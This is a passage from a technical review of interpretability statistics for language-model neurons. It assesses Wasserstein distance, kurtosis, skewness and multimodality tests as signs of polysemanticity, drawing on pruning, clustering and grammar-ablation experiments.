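Whatever WD measures, neurons with high WD are hard for a model to do without. Sawmya and colleagues pruned 3% of the neurons in each linear layer of Llama-3-8B's MLP blocks, using SparseGPT, which sets some weights to zero and adjusts the others to compensate. Perplexity rose far more when they pruned the neurons with the highest WD than when they pruned random neurons. It also rose more than when they pruned the neurons with the highest average output, the highest output variance or the largest average weights.

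The gap grew as the team removed more of each neuron's weights. When they removed 95% or more, the model's performance collapsed on tests of reading comprehension, knowledge, mathematics and general reasoning. Pruning random neurons just as heavily did not cause this.

The comparison groups make this a fairly strong result. A neuron with a large output variance or large weights could matter only because it has a large effect on the next layer, but standardising removes this information about size from WD. The shape of the distribution therefore predicts something that output variance and weight size don't.

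But a neuron can be hard to prune without being polysemantic. As Sawmya and colleagues removed more of a Wasserstein neuron's weights, its output distribution became more Gaussian, possibly because the original weights were closely aligned with some structure in the inputs and removing weights turned the neuron towards a more random direction, where a Gaussian shape is normal. That would also happen to a neuron aligned with a single feature.

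These neurons also don't seem to be the main obstacle to pruning a whole model. The team left the top 3% of neurons by WD intact in Llama-2-7B and pruned the rest a little harder, keeping the same total number of weights. Compared with pruning evenly, this raised perplexity from 33.26 to 40.40 when 80% of the weights were removed, and from 6.22 to 6.26 when half were removed.

### Splitting the inputs into clusters

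If a neuron's distribution is irregular because the neuron handles several kinds of input, the irregularity should shrink when you look at each kind separately. Sawmya and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call Sparse Expansion. They sorted each layer's input vectors into 16 clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points. They made 16 copies of the layer and pruned each copy with SparseGPT, using only the inputs from one cluster. When the model runs, each token goes to the copy for its cluster.

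In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, the team compared each neuron's overall WD with its average WD within the clusters, weighted by cluster size. For this comparison, they counted the 10% of neurons with the highest WD as Wasserstein neurons. WD was lower within clusters for 98% of these neurons, with a median decrease of 42%. Among all neurons in the layer, it was lower for 68%, with a median decrease of 19%.

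MD also fell for 96% of the Wasserstein neurons, but only by a median of 9%. This drop isn't directly comparable to the drop in WD, because WD can fall to zero, while MD can't if the neuron's outputs vary. If the dice-and-poetry neuron became perfectly Gaussian, its WD would drop by 100%, but its ratio of mean gap to median gap would drop by only 14%, from 1.38 to 1.18.

Splitting the inputs also repaired more of the damage from pruning in neurons with a high WD. In Llama-2-7B with 90% of the weights removed, it improved the output of the neuron with a WD of 0.050 by 18% and the output of the neuron with a WD of 0.524 by 77%. The low-WD neuron's clusters all covered about the same range of values, while the high-WD neuron's clusters covered different parts of the distribution. WD predicted the improvement better than the mean or variance of a neuron's outputs did, and much better than the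 number of Gaussian components in a fitted mixture.

This is the best evidence in the paper that different kinds of input drive these neurons to different levels, as the prediction of separate peaks requires. But it doesn't show that those kinds of input are unrelated. If k-means happened to sort tokens by how rude they are, each cluster would contain one level of rudeness. The WD of the rudeness neuron would then drop to zero within every cluster, even though the neuron responds to only one feature. As with faceted neurons, someone would have to read the text in the clusters to tell whether they contain unrelated kinds of input or different levels of one feature.

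The comparison with other neurons is also less striking because a neuron already close to Gaussian has little room to get closer. You would therefore expect the largest decreases among the neurons that started with the highest WD.

### When the neurons appear in training

EleutherAI released copies of the Pythia models saved at many points in training, so researchers can follow individual neurons over time. Sawmya and colleagues used 17 copies of Pythia-1.4B. At the start, when the weights were random, all the neurons in the layer they studied were close to Gaussian, as expected from the results on random projections. Some became strongly non-Gaussian within 5,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and their WD then levelled off.

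*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* also reports an early rise, within about 50 billion tokens. The two papers measured changes in these neurons' weights differently. Sawmya and colleagues found that high-WD neurons ended up no further from their initial weights than other neurons did. The later paper compared successive copies of the model and found that these neurons changed more than average early in training and less than average afterwards. These findings can both be true, because a neuron whose weights change early and then settle may end up no further from its starting point than one whose weights change steadily.

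The early timing doesn't favour either view of what the neurons do. A network might learn a few clean and useful features first, or it might start packing several features into one neuron as soon as it has learned more features than it has neurons.

### Grammar

The strongest evidence about what Wasserstein neurons do comes from disabling part of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base, *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* took the top 1% of neurons by WD in each gate projection and set their negative pre-activations to zero, leaving positive values unchanged. The experiment targeted negative values because the distributions of Wasserstein neurons in these layers depart from a Gaussian mostly on the negative side. The change seems small, because SiLU turns every negative pre-activation into a number between about −0.28 and 0.

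They measured grammar with two sets of sentence pairs. In each pair, one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't, as in "The keys on the table are old" and "The keys on the table is old". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score about 50%. Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE) has about 350,000 pairs that test a few specific rules, while BLiMP has 67,000 pairs and covers more of English grammar.

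The change cut Llama's score on TSE from 84.4 to 55.2, not far above guessing. Making the same change to a random 1% of neurons gave a score of 84.1. However, the first change also made the model worse at predicting text, so the drop on TSE might have been part of a general decline. As a control, the researchers zeroed the negative values of more and more neurons, starting with those with the lowest WD, until perplexity on WikiText-2 had risen by the same amount. In Llama this took the bottom 40% of neurons in each layer, and the model then scored 85.9 on TSE, slightly above its original score.

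The team also gave the models eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The "other tests" rows below are simple averages of these eight scores.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Top 1% by WD | Low-WD control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama, other tests | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 | 73.9 |
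| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Mistral, other tests | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 | 73.2 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, other tests | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.8 |

In Llama and Mistral, changing a few high-WD neurons mostly harms grammar, while changing many low-WD neurons mostly harms performance on the other tests. The pattern is much weaker in Qwen, where the high-WD change does more harm than the control on both grammar tests but about as much on the other tests. BLiMP scores drop modestly in all three models, so the near-collapse on TSE applies to the few rules that TSE covers and not to grammar as a whole.

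Compared with the control, the high-WD change made Llama worse at predicting determiners (such as "the"), auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. The sign of the negative activations also matters. When the team flipped the sign of these activations in the top 2% of neurons instead of removing them, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277.

Another experiment links the damage to the shape of the distribution. The team disabled the negative values of the top 5% of neurons in copies of Pythia-1.4B from different points in training. This harmed grammar more as the average WD of these neurons rose. The damage from the random and low-WD controls showed little or no correlation with that average. The team also reports that WD and grammar scores rise together during training, but this is weaker evidence because many things improve as a model trains.

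The choice of intervention somewhat favours the result. Removing negative values disrupts a neuron whose informative values are mostly negative more than one whose informative values are positive. So the experiment shows that models use the negative values of Wasserstein neurons for grammar, but it doesn't show that low-WD neurons contribute little to grammar.

### Does "entangled" mean polysemantic?

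Sawmya and colleagues suspect that every neuron is polysemantic to some degree, and they call all neurons polysemantic. They regard Wasserstein neurons as the most obviously entangled. The argument has some force. If features crowd together in a layer, a neuron that serves several of them needs to make fine distinctions, and the clustering experiment shows that different groups of inputs occupy different parts of Wasserstein neurons' distributions. Almost all neurons also improved to some extent when the team split the inputs, as one would expect if polysemanticity were a matter of degree.

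But if all neurons are assumed to be polysemantic, there are no monosemantic neurons to compare them with. The experiments can show that high-WD neurons differ from low-WD ones, but not that they differ in how many unrelated concepts they respond to.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, also uses the word "entangled" but distinguishes it from superposition. It describes a single neuron separating closely related inputs as a complementary case, and elsewhere as an orthogonal form of entanglement.

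Polysemanticity and entanglement are in some ways opposites. A neuron that fires equally on dice and on poetry gives similar outputs for inputs that are presumably quite different, whereas an entangled neuron gives different outputs for similar inputs. Only the second behaviour raises MD, because a pair with a small output gap and a large input distance lowers the average. A neuron could do both, but the definition of MD doesn't require it to.

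A good detector for a single feature should also have a high MD. If two passages differ only in that one has "and" where the other has "or", a neuron that detects "and" must give them different outputs. The more cleanly it detects "and", the more it separates similar inputs.

Some Wasserstein neurons draw coherent distinctions between tokens and look close to monosemantic. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* examines the pairs of tokens that individual Wasserstein neurons in one layer of Pythia-1.4B separated most, relative to the distance between the tokens. Neuron 1168 separates "and" from a variety of other tokens, and neuron 6984 selects determiners. Others pick out past-tense verbs, numbers or punctuation.

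A single feature like this can produce a high WD. If determiners make up 10% of tokens and raise a neuron's value by 5, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the neuron's WD is about 0.32. That is higher than the 0.28 of the neuron that responds to both dice and poetry.

These examples don't prove that the neurons are monosemantic either. For the neuron it studied most closely, the team drew 2,000 random tokens, formed 1,000 pairs and looked at the ten pairs that the neuron separated most. A sample of that size contains plenty of determiners and punctuation marks but probably few or no examples of any given rare concept. The French neuron and the "Schönhe" neuron show how a small set of top examples can hide a neuron's other responses. For several neurons, the researchers found that the grammatical categories were more common among the 50 most separated pairs than in the text as a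 whole. This makes it unlikely that the patterns appear only because those categories are common, but it doesn't show what else each neuron responds to.

In some cases, whether a neuron is polysemantic also depends on what counts as one feature. Neuron 5176 has different negative pre-activations on "for" and "the", and GELU preserves much of the difference. For example, GELU maps −0.75 to −0.17 and −3 to almost zero. One could describe the neuron as responding to two features, prepositions and determiners, at two levels, or as representing one feature, a word's grammatical role, with several values. Even on the first description the features are related, so the neuron would be faceted rather than polysemantic.

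The more cautious description fits the evidence better. WD finds neurons that are sensitive to pruning, often seem to separate similar inputs, and in at least two models matter a great deal for certain rules of grammar. None of these experiments measures how many unrelated concepts a neuron responds to. Kong and colleagues now characterise Wasserstein neurons by how they map inputs to outputs, and select the top 1% by MD for their analyses, so the term "Wasserstein neuron" no longer refers only to neurons selected by Wasserstein distance.

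## What do kurtosis and skewness measure?

WD averages the gaps between a neuron's values and a Gaussian's, so ordinary tokens count as much as unusual ones. Skewness and kurtosis are older statistics that depend mostly on a few extreme tokens. Researchers who apply them to neurons have usually taken a strongly non-Gaussian distribution as a sign of one clean feature, whereas Sawmya and colleagues, using WD, took it as a sign of several entangled ones.

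If t is a neuron's standardised value on a token, then:

skewness = mean of t³

excess kurtosis = mean of t⁴ − 3

Cubing preserves the sign, so skewness is positive when the extreme values are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. A fourth power is never negative, so extreme values on either side raise kurtosis. Subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian a kurtosis of zero. Some papers don't subtract 3, so a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 in their tables.

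### Tails, not peaks

Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that kurtosis measures how prone a distribution is to outliers and shows almost nothing about how pointed its peak is, though people often describe it as a measure of the peak. Kurtosis averages the fourth power of each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A value half a standard deviation away therefore adds 1/16 to the sum, while a value ten standard deviations away adds 10,000. In a Gaussian, the 68% of values within one standard deviation of the mean supply only about 4% of the kurtosis.

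High kurtosis therefore does not indicate two peaks. If half of a neuron's standardised values are −1 and half are +1, every t⁴ is 1 and the excess kurtosis is −2. This is the lowest possible value, because the mean of t² is always 1 and the mean of t⁴ can't be less than the square of the mean of t². *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* attributes the low value to the distribution's lack of tails, since every value is exactly one standard deviation from the mean. A uniform distribution, which has no peak, has an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

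The dice-and-poetry neuron has four peaks and a high excess kurtosis of 19.8, but the kurtosis is high because the concepts are rare. If each concept appeared on half of all tokens instead of 1%, the peaks would still be at 0, 5, 10 and 15 and would be much easier to see, but the excess kurtosis would be −1.3.

A distribution with several peaks can have zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis, as a normal distribution does. For example, if a neuron's value is −1 on a sixth of tokens, +1 on another sixth and 0 on the rest, both statistics are exactly zero, although the histogram has three separate spikes. *A brief overview of kurtosis* notes that skewness and kurtosis perform poorly as tests of whether a distribution is normal, which led statisticians to look for alternatives.

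### One feature: a measure of rarity

Take a neuron without noise that responds to a single on/off feature with firing rate p. Let its value be 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The mean is p and the variance is p(1 − p). When the feature is present, the value is 1 − p above the mean, and when it is absent, the value is p below. The average fourth power of these deviations is:

p(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)p⁴ = p(1 − p)[1 − 3p(1 − p)]

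Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives:

excess kurtosis = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6

The same steps with cubes give a skewness of (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)). Neither formula depends on how strongly the neuron responds, because standardising removes that scale.

| Firing rate | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 995 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 95 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| 21% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
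| 50% | 0 | −2 |

A perfectly monosemantic neuron can therefore have almost any kurtosis, depending on how common its feature is. For rare features, the formula is close to 1/p, so kurtosis mainly measures how rare the feature is.

### Several features: the effective number

The fourth cumulant is useful for studying a neuron that adds up several features, because the fourth cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their fourth cumulants. A variable's fourth cumulant is the mean fourth power of its deviations from its mean, minus three times its squared variance. Dividing it by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis.

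Take two independent variables A and B, each with mean zero, and write V for a variance. Expanding the fourth power of their sum, and dropping the terms that average to zero, gives:

mean of (A + B)⁴ = mean of A⁴ + 6·V(A)·V(B) + mean of B⁴

Three times the squared variance of the sum is:

3[V(A) + V(B)]² = 3V(A)² + 6·V(A)·V(B) + 3V(B)²

When we subtract the second line from the first, the middle terms cancel, leaving the fourth cumulant of A plus the fourth cumulant of B.

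Now let a neuron respond to n independent features with weights r₁ to rₙ. Assume that all the features have the same distribution, with excess kurtosis K. Multiplying a feature by r multiplies its variance by r² and its fourth cumulant by r⁴. The neuron's excess kurtosis is then:

K × (r₁⁴ + … + rₙ⁴) / (r₁² + … + rₙ²)² = K / N

where N = (r₁² + … + rₙ²)² / (r₁⁴ + … + rₙ⁴)

N is the effective number of features. It equals n if a neuron responds equally to n features, so it is 1 if the neuron responds to only one. In the discussion of independent component analysis, N was 2 when the combination contained both voices equally. More features mean lower kurtosis, so a researcher might take high kurtosis as a sign that a neuron is monosemantic.

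N weights features by strength, so it can differ a lot from the number of concepts a person would list. N is 1.47 for the dice-and-poetry neuron, with responses of 5 and 10, and 3.96 for a neuron with one response of 10 and a hundred faint responses of 1. Someone reading examples would probably call the first neuron polysemantic and the second monosemantic.

Skewness also shrinks as a neuron responds to more features, but more slowly than excess kurtosis. If the neuron has equal positive responses to n features, its skewness is one feature's skewness divided by √n. With 100 features, skewness is a tenth of its one-feature value, and excess kurtosis is a hundredth. Unlike kurtosis, skewness also depends on the signs of the responses. If a neuron responds to dice at 5 and to poetry at −5, and both are equally common, its skewness is zero, but its excess kurtosis is the same as if both responses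 were positive.

Gaussian noise has a fourth cumulant of zero, so it adds to the variance without adding anything to the numerator. This multiplies the excess kurtosis by the square of the share of variance that comes from features:

excess kurtosis = (K / N) × (variance from features / total variance)²

Noise can greatly reduce kurtosis. If a neuron responds to a single feature that is present on 1% of tokens, its activations have an excess kurtosis of 95 without noise. With noise of standard deviation 1, the excess kurtosis is 61 if the neuron's response to the feature is 20, 24 if the response is 10, and 3.7 if it is 5. Kurtosis therefore depends on how strongly a neuron responds compared with its noise, as well as on how many features it responds to and how rare they are.

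The formula also explains why excess kurtosis rose up to four concepts and then fell in the earlier example with noise of 1 and responses of 5. Each extra concept raises N, which lowers excess kurtosis, but it also raises the share of variance that comes from features, which increases excess kurtosis. The peak occurs when features and noise contribute equal variance, which happens here at about four concepts.

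### Many features or one common feature?

Even without noise, the histogram gives the ratio K/N but not K and N separately. Ten equally weighted features that are each present on 1% of tokens give an excess kurtosis of 95/10, or 9.5, and so does a single feature present on 6.9% of tokens. Someone who knew the features' firing rates could work out N, but a label-free method usually doesn't have those rates.

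Skewness may distinguish the ten rare features from the single feature, which have the same excess kurtosis. *Lottery Spending* cites a general rule that excess kurtosis is at least squared skewness minus 2. A single on/off feature has exactly this minimum. For n equal, independent on/off features, squared skewness minus excess kurtosis is 2/n. The ten rare features have a squared skewness of 9.7, so the difference is 0.2 and n is 10. The single feature has a squared skewness of 11.5, so the difference is 2 and n is 1.

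The formula only works if there is no noise, every feature is either on or off, and all features have the same firing rate and weight. Suppose the neuron with the single feature has a response of 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its excess kurtosis is then 3.6 and its squared skewness is 2.7, so the formula gives −2.2 features.

### Why WD and kurtosis pick different neurons

WD and kurtosis can rank the same neurons in nearly opposite orders. The table compares four distributions from the examples so far, including the neuron that responds only to determiners.

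| Distribution | WD | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal spikes | 0.54 | 0 | −2 |
| Three spikes | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Determiners only | 0.32 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Dice and poetry | 0.28 | 3.3 | 19.8 |

A few extreme values are enough to give a neuron a high kurtosis, but its WD is high only if a large share of its values are out of place. If one token in a thousand has an activation ten standard deviations from the mean, these tokens add 10 to the kurtosis but less than 0.01 to the average gap that WD measures.

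The same thing happens in a real model. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* compared the top 1% of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons by WD and by MD. It also ranked the neurons by the absolute values of skewness and excess kurtosis, to check that WD wasn't just picking up asymmetry or heavy tails. It measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The ranges below cover all 32 layers, and the last column converts the index into a number of neurons.

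| Rankings compared | Jaccard index | Neurons in both top 143s |
|---|---|---|
| WD and MD | 0.67–0.83 | 115–130 |
| WD and skewness | 0.24–0.53 | 56–99 |
| WD and kurtosis | 0.08–0.28 | 22–63 |
| MD and skewness | 0.20–0.56 | 47–103 |
| MD and kurtosis | 0.05–0.29 | 14–65 |

Two unrelated rankings would share between one and two neurons by chance, so all these statistics are somewhat related. But in every layer, more than half of the top neurons by WD are missing from the top 1% by kurtosis, and the overlap is smallest in the first and last layers. A researcher who used WD to flag "non-Gaussian" neurons would mostly be studying different neurons from one who used kurtosis.

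Taking the absolute value of excess kurtosis does little to help find neurons with two balanced peaks. Excess kurtosis can't go below −2 but has no upper limit, so if the cut-off for the top 1% is above 2, every neuron selected has heavy tails.

The comparison makes it unlikely that heavy tails explain most of the agreement between WD and MD, but the distribution's shape could still play a part. Like WD, the ratio of a neuron's mean to median output gap can be high without the very extreme values that raise kurtosis most.

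### Neurons that recur across training runs

The best-known use of these statistics on neurons comes from a 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues of "universal" neurons, which reappear when someone retrains the model from a different random starting point. They guessed that such neurons would be more likely to be monosemantic. Using five versions of GPT2-medium, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one version with those of every neuron in the other four.

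For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other versions and averaged these values. They then subtracted a baseline computed by randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5, and 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

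Universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis in their pre-activations, while other neurons in the same layer usually had a skewness near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. Universal neurons also had large negative biases and were active less often. Gurnee and colleagues describe them as usually negative but occasionally very positive, as one would expect if each fires only when a specific feature is present. When the team examined universal neurons by hand, many had clear interpretations. Some respond to a single word or to a comma in the previous token, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one universal neuron that fires most strongly on that letter.

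This is some evidence that high kurtosis accompanies clear interpretations, but it has two gaps. The first is that a neuron can recur across training runs without being monosemantic. Two noiseless neurons could both respond at 10 to dice, while one also responds at 5 to poetry and the other at 5 to chess. If the three concepts are independent and equally common, the neurons have a correlation of 0.8, and they would pass the test as long as the baseline was below 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues suggest something similar as one possible explanation for why the same model contains several near-copies of one neuron. The copies may agree on common features but be polysemantic with different sets of rarer ones.

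The second gap is that they selected neurons by universality and then looked at kurtosis. To use kurtosis as a detector, we would need to know how many high-kurtosis neurons are monosemantic, including those that aren't universal. A neuron that responds to several rare, unrelated word sequences, as neurons that detect compound words do, would also have activations that are usually negative and occasionally very positive.

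The result seems to conflict with the idea that non-Gaussian neurons are the most entangled, but the two claims may concern different neurons. Universal neurons have a long tail of positive values, whereas the Wasserstein neurons in gate projections depart from a Gaussian mostly on the negative side. The small overlap between WD and kurtosis in Llama also suggests that the neurons differ, but none of these studies compared the two groups in one model.

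*Neurons Speak in Ranges* also reports distributions close to a Gaussian in GPT-2. Their skewness is within 0.002 of zero, and their kurtosis is 3.7 on film reviews and 3.9 on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. The paper treats these as nearly normal, so it presumably hasn't subtracted 3, and the excess kurtosis is 0.7 to 0.9. The convention matters a lot because, in the earlier example with noise, a neuron with 100 concepts had an excess kurtosis of 0.9 and a neuron with one had 3.7. A skewness near zero is hard to interpret if it is an average over neurons, because positive and negative values cancel.

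### Does high kurtosis go with interpretability?

A few studies have looked for a direct link, mostly in directions that an algorithm extracts from a model's activations rather than in its neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) correlated the directions' automated interpretability scores with the shapes of their activation distributions. They expected interference from many other active features to be roughly normally distributed, by the central limit theorem, so that real features would stand out by their heavy tails.

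The correlations were weak. The paper's text gives 0.19 for skewness and 0.24 for kurtosis, but its table gives 0.20 and 0.15. Even at 0.24, kurtosis would account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Mean and variance had weaker correlations, at −0.09 and 0.02.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, used independent component analysis to find highly non-Gaussian directions in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They recorded a million activation vectors per layer and scaled them all to the same length, because a few unusually long vectors made the search unstable. Random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero. Directions from sparse autoencoders had higher values, although the autoencoders were not trained to produce high kurtosis. Directions from independent component analysis had the highest values.

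Annotators then examined 150 randomly chosen components from that analysis and tried to falsify labels by writing prompts that should or shouldn't activate the component. They found a usable label for 142 and were highly confident in 127. But the method had already selected these components for being non-Gaussian, so the audit can't show how much harder it would have been to label directions with low kurtosis.

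Liu and Han also offer an explanation for the link, based on how much text a component needs to activate. For each component, they took examples that activated it strongly and cut the earlier text to find how many tokens, up to and including the activating one, were enough to activate it again. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. One GPT-2 component that responds to the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only that word. Another, which responds when a section heading repeats an earlier one, has an excess kurtosis of 23 and needs almost eight tokens on average.

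A component that responds to one word is easy to explain because the word appears in every top example. A component that depends on a long passage is harder to explain from its top examples, but it may still represent a single feature. A correlation between kurtosis and interpretability scores could therefore come partly from how easy the features are to describe, not from how many features each component represents. Liu and Han treat their result as correlational.

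Some of the difference in kurtosis between the two components may also arise because one trigger is rarer than the other. Under the formula for on/off features without noise, an excess kurtosis of 298 corresponds to a firing rate of about 0.3%, and 23 corresponds to about 3.6%.

### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

Some papers report the kurtosis of a neuron's effects on the model's next-token scores, rather than of its activations. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, which raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Multiplying this vector by the matrix that produces the scores gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can compute the kurtosis of these numbers without running any text through the model.

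Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis to find neurons that affect a small set of predictions. One neuron in GPT2-medium raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and has little effect on most other tokens. Its effects across the vocabulary have high kurtosis and positive skewness. The effects of a neuron that lowers the scores of tokens containing an opening bracket have high kurtosis and negative skewness.

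Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose high vocabulary kurtosis as a sign of monosemanticity and describe neurons with low values as polysemantic. They tested it on "concept vectors", neurons that earlier researchers had identified as strongly promoting one concept. The median concept vector had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

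The separation is clear, but it is partly a result of how the test neurons were chosen. Concept vectors show a coherent pattern in the tokens they promote, and a neuron that strongly promotes a small set of tokens will tend to have a high vocabulary kurtosis. The test also doesn't show how vocabulary kurtosis behaves when a neuron promotes two unrelated sets of tokens. A neuron that promoted 50 words about cooking and 50 about law equally would have the same vocabulary kurtosis as one that promoted 100 words about cooking just as strongly.

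Avrahamy and colleagues have better evidence for a method they built on the statistic. The method rotates a neuron's weight vector towards nearby directions with high vocabulary kurtosis and treats each one as a separate part of the neuron. When they removed one part from a neuron's input weights, the neuron's activation fell towards zero on the examples they had matched to that part and stayed about the same on the others. This suggests that the method can separate different things a neuron responds to. But it requires changing the weights and checking the neuron's response to particular inputs, which gives much more information than a single kurtosis value.

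A neuron can also have low vocabulary kurtosis but high activation kurtosis. A neuron that fires on French text might slightly raise the scores of thousands of French tokens, which would give it a low vocabulary kurtosis even if it responded to nothing else. If French were rare in the text, the same neuron could have a very high activation kurtosis.

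## Can tests for several peaks count a neuron's concepts?

WD and kurtosis measure how far a neuron's values depart from a Gaussian, but they don't count groups among those values. Other methods test whether the values form separate groups, and some estimate how many there are. If each concept activated the neuron at a different level, the number of groups might show how many concepts the neuron responds to.

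Psychologists reason similarly about response times. In *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, Freeman and Dale (2012) explain that if people sometimes rely on one mental process and sometimes need a second process to correct it, their responses should fall into two groups, so two peaks would be evidence for two processes. But the two groups often don't form separate peaks, and then this inference can't be made.

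### Components are not peaks

Suppose a neuron's values come from two equally large groups of tokens. Each group has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are a distance d apart. The midpoint between the means is d/2 from each. A Gaussian curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. So if d is less than 2, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, and their sum has a single peak there. If d is more than 2, both curves bend upwards at the midpoint, and their sum has a valley there with a peak on each side.

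If one group is smaller, the means have to be further apart. A second peak appears only if, somewhere between the means, the smaller curve rises faster than the larger one falls. When the smaller group contains a share w of the tokens, comparing the slopes gives this condition:

½d√(d² − 4) − 2 ln[½(d + √(d² − 4))] > ln[(1 − w)/w]

| Share of tokens in the smaller group | Distance needed for a second peak |
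|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 4.7 |

The dice-and-poetry neuron has a response of 5 to dice, which is high enough to produce a peak. If the response were 4, the dice tokens would only form a shoulder on the main curve. Someone with labels could still separate them from tokens with neither concept, because a cut-off at 2 would put about 98% of each group on the correct side.

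### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test, from 1985, uses a neuron's cumulative distribution, which gives the share of tokens with activations at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Among all curves with this shape, the test finds the one whose largest vertical gap from the neuron's curve is smallest, and that gap is the dip.

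The dip is zero for any distribution with one peak. For the neuron with half its values at −1 and half at +1, it is 0.25, the highest possible value. This neuron's cumulative curve jumps by 0.5 at each spike. The cumulative curve of a one-peaked distribution can jump only at its peak, so it can match at most one of the two jumps. At the other spike, the closest such curve passes through the middle of the jump, which leaves a gap of 0.25 on either side.

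The null hypothesis is that the values come from a distribution with one peak. To get a p-value, a researcher compares the dip with the dips of many random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. Quantargo's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, a guide to a software version of the test, gives the alternative hypothesis as at least two peaks. A low p-value is evidence against a single peak, but it doesn't show how many peaks there are.

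Comparing with a uniform distribution makes the test very cautious, so it can easily miss real second peaks. Because a uniform distribution is flat, chance clumps in a sample easily look like extra peaks, and its samples tend to have larger dips than samples from a bell curve. Cheng and Hall (1998), in *Calibrating the excess mass and dip tests of modality*, note that the test's false-positive rate falls to zero as the sample grows, whatever rate the researcher chose.

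*Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* gives an idea of how cautious the test is. The paper reports results for 22,283 genes, with a 5% significance level and a threshold for 200 samples. The test flagged eight genes. If every gene had one peak and the false-positive rate were really 5%, it would have flagged about 1,100 by chance. Another score, used with its recommended cut-off, flagged 1,596.

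Cheng and Hall reduce this problem by replacing the uniform distribution with a one-peaked distribution whose peak is about as sharp as the data's. In their simulations with 200 values from a Gaussian, a test set to a 5% false-positive rate had an actual rate of 4.8%.

Even a well-calibrated dip test can miss rare concepts, because the size of the dip depends on how many tokens contain them. If a neuron's main curve has one peak and all the other values lie to its right, the dip is at most half the share of tokens in those other groups. For the dice-and-poetry neuron, about 2% of tokens contain either concept, so the dip can't exceed about 0.01, even though the distribution has four peaks. That is below the gene study's threshold of 0.037 for 200 samples. A larger sample lowers the threshold, but the dip remains far less sensitive to rare concepts than to common ones.

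### Silverman's bandwidth test

Silverman's test, from 1981, smooths the histogram until only one peak remains. It replaces every value with a bell curve of width h, called the bandwidth, and adds the curves. With a very small h, almost every value has its own peak, and the peaks merge as h increases. The smallest h that leaves one peak is the "critical bandwidth", and it is large if the data contain two large, well-separated groups.

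The null hypothesis is again that there is one peak. To test it, a researcher draws new samples from the smoothed one-peaked curve and finds the critical bandwidth of each. The p-value is the share of these samples that need more smoothing than the original data did. If the test rejects one peak, the researcher can repeat it with two peaks as the null hypothesis, then three, and stop at the first number the test doesn't reject. The resulting count is only the smallest number of peaks compatible with the data under this test.

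This test is also conservative. Cheng and Hall cite a calculation that, in large samples, a nominal false-positive rate of 5% corresponds to an actual rate of 1%. They also found that the test handles tails poorly, because a few outlying values can form small peaks by chance and the smoothing has to be strong enough to remove those too. For some heavy-tailed distributions, the critical bandwidth grows without limit as the sample grows.

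To evaluate the test fairly in their simulations, Cheng and Hall applied it only to values within 1.5 standard deviations of a true peak. They knew where the peaks were because they had designed the distributions. A researcher studying a neuron doesn't have this information, and trimming the tails could remove activations from rare concepts. Keeping only values near the main peak of the dice-and-poetry neuron would discard nearly all the tokens about dice or poetry.

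### Gaussian mixtures

A mixture model describes the histogram as a sum of bell curves and estimates each curve's mean, width and share of the values. The usual fitting method starts with a guess at the curves, then repeatedly calculates the probability that each value came from each curve and uses these probabilities to update the curves. The result can depend on the initial guess, so researchers often try several.

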